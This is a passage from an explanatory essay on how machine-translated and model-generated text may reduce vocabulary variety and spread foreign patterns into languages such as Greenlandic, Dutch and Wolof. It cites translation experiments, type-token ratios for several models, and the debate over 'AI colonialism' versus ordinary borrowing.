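New native text limits the spread of the phrase, so a language with many writers has some protection that Greenlandic lacks. If those writers begin to use the phrase more, *n* rises too, and the protection weakens.

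The assumption that every model adds the same amount is probably too pessimistic. Shterionov and colleagues describe an experiment by Aranberri and Pascual (2025), who trained a series of translation systems, each on the output of earlier ones. The variety of vocabulary fell at first, then kept falling much more slowly, while the variety of word forms stayed comparatively stable.

Shterionov and colleagues tested one round of translation rather than the repeated cycle, and their figures indicate how much variety a single round can remove. They had four models translate three kinds of English sentences, 1,000 of each, into Dutch, and compared the results with human Dutch. The table shows the type-token ratio, which is higher when the vocabulary is more varied.

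| Writer | News | Poetry | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23.2% | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 22.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.3% | 30.3% | 20.8% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 22.7% | 28.8% | 20.9% |
| mBART, an older system | 21.1% | 27.0% | 19.7% |

In news and literature, the three newer models came close to the human level or slightly exceeded it. The large gap in poetry is partly due to an unfair comparison, because the human texts were original Dutch poems and the models worked from English translations of them.

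Such ratios can miss a loss of variety across texts. A thousand texts from one model may each be varied and still resemble one another more than texts by a thousand people writing about the same event. Shterionov and colleagues found that the newer models' translations were harder to tell apart from each other than from human text. If so, a reader who switches from one chatbot to another might not encounter more variety. The researchers also grouped similar texts, but this adds little support because the groups were barely distinct, and human and model texts fell into them in almost the same proportions.

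### Is this harm or ordinary borrowing?

Agarwal and colleagues see the changes they found as evidence of "AI colonialism". They say technology companies pay workers in poorer countries very little to label data, then build products around Western norms. They worry that constant suggestions from one culture may lead people to see their own festivals and foods as outsiders do, and eventually to think less of them.

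The complaint is also about who makes the decisions. In *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP*, Held, Harris and colleagues (2023) found that, over seven decades, institutions in Western Europe and in settler states that Britain founded, such as the United States, consistently published more than 60% of the papers on language technology. They argue that the people who assemble a dataset also choose its categories and instructions, and that even well-meaning developers later build on those choices.

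The main reply is that languages have always borrowed. People borrow to name new things, to gain prestige, and because keeping two languages apart takes effort. Redelinghuys gives the word "angel" as an example. The Hebrew word for "messenger" could also mean an angel, so Bible translators gave the Greek *angelos* the same second meaning. The word later passed through Latin into Italian and French. Translation brought a religious idea into these languages, and their speakers adopted it. Even-Zohar (2017) argues that once a community has adopted something, its origin no longer matters to most members, and its success becomes "a domestic matter".

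This reply is weaker where machines write much of the text. Greek speakers decided whether to keep using *angelos* in its new sense, but a phrase on a Greenlandic page that nobody has read can enter the next model's training data without any Greenlander having used it. The comparison with ordinary borrowing therefore suits Swedish better than Greenlandic. Even so, a phrase in a model's output is not yet part of the language, and speakers can choose not to use it.

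Defenders of borrowing can cite the experiment, in which no Indian participant whose record the researchers examined ended up writing about the first celebrity the model suggested. But an unwanted celebrity is easier to reject than an unfamiliar sentence pattern. Matras argues that people are more aware of borrowed words than of borrowed patterns, and the marks of translation are mostly patterns. The German studies are somewhat reassuring, because they tracked such features over twenty years or more and few of them spread.

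It is also hard to say which native standard a model should follow. Norwegian has two written standards, and Swahili speakers in Nairobi and Zanzibar may disagree about what sounds natural. Agarwal and colleagues concede that treating India as one culture could itself contribute to cultural erasure. A developer who trained a model on one group's standard of good Swahili could similarly contribute to erasing other groups' usage. Still, speakers can agree that a garbled machine translation is not Greenlandic, even if they disagree about what the best Greenlandic is.

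The strongest argument on this side is that people need usable tools. The suggestions cut the Indian participants' writing time by 35%, and Held and colleagues acknowledge that language technology can create economic opportunities and aid education. The alternative to imperfect text in one's own language may be English. House reports that German, French and Spanish translations of some corporate texts became hard to find because companies had stopped commissioning them and used the English originals.

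Agarwal and colleagues argue that writing tools can be useful without imposing a style. A program could prompt users for samples of their work or for where the text will be read. This is feasible for Indian English, since GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once a participant's text had established an Indian context. For a language such as Wolof, the developer may not have enough native text for the model to adapt to.

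Held and colleagues describe a cycle in which a language's existing websites attract speakers to the internet, and some of these speakers then add native text of their own. A chatbot that works tolerably in Wolof could help start that cycle, or its output could fill the web before Wolof speakers publish much themselves. The first outcome would lower *m* in the calculation above, and the second would raise it.
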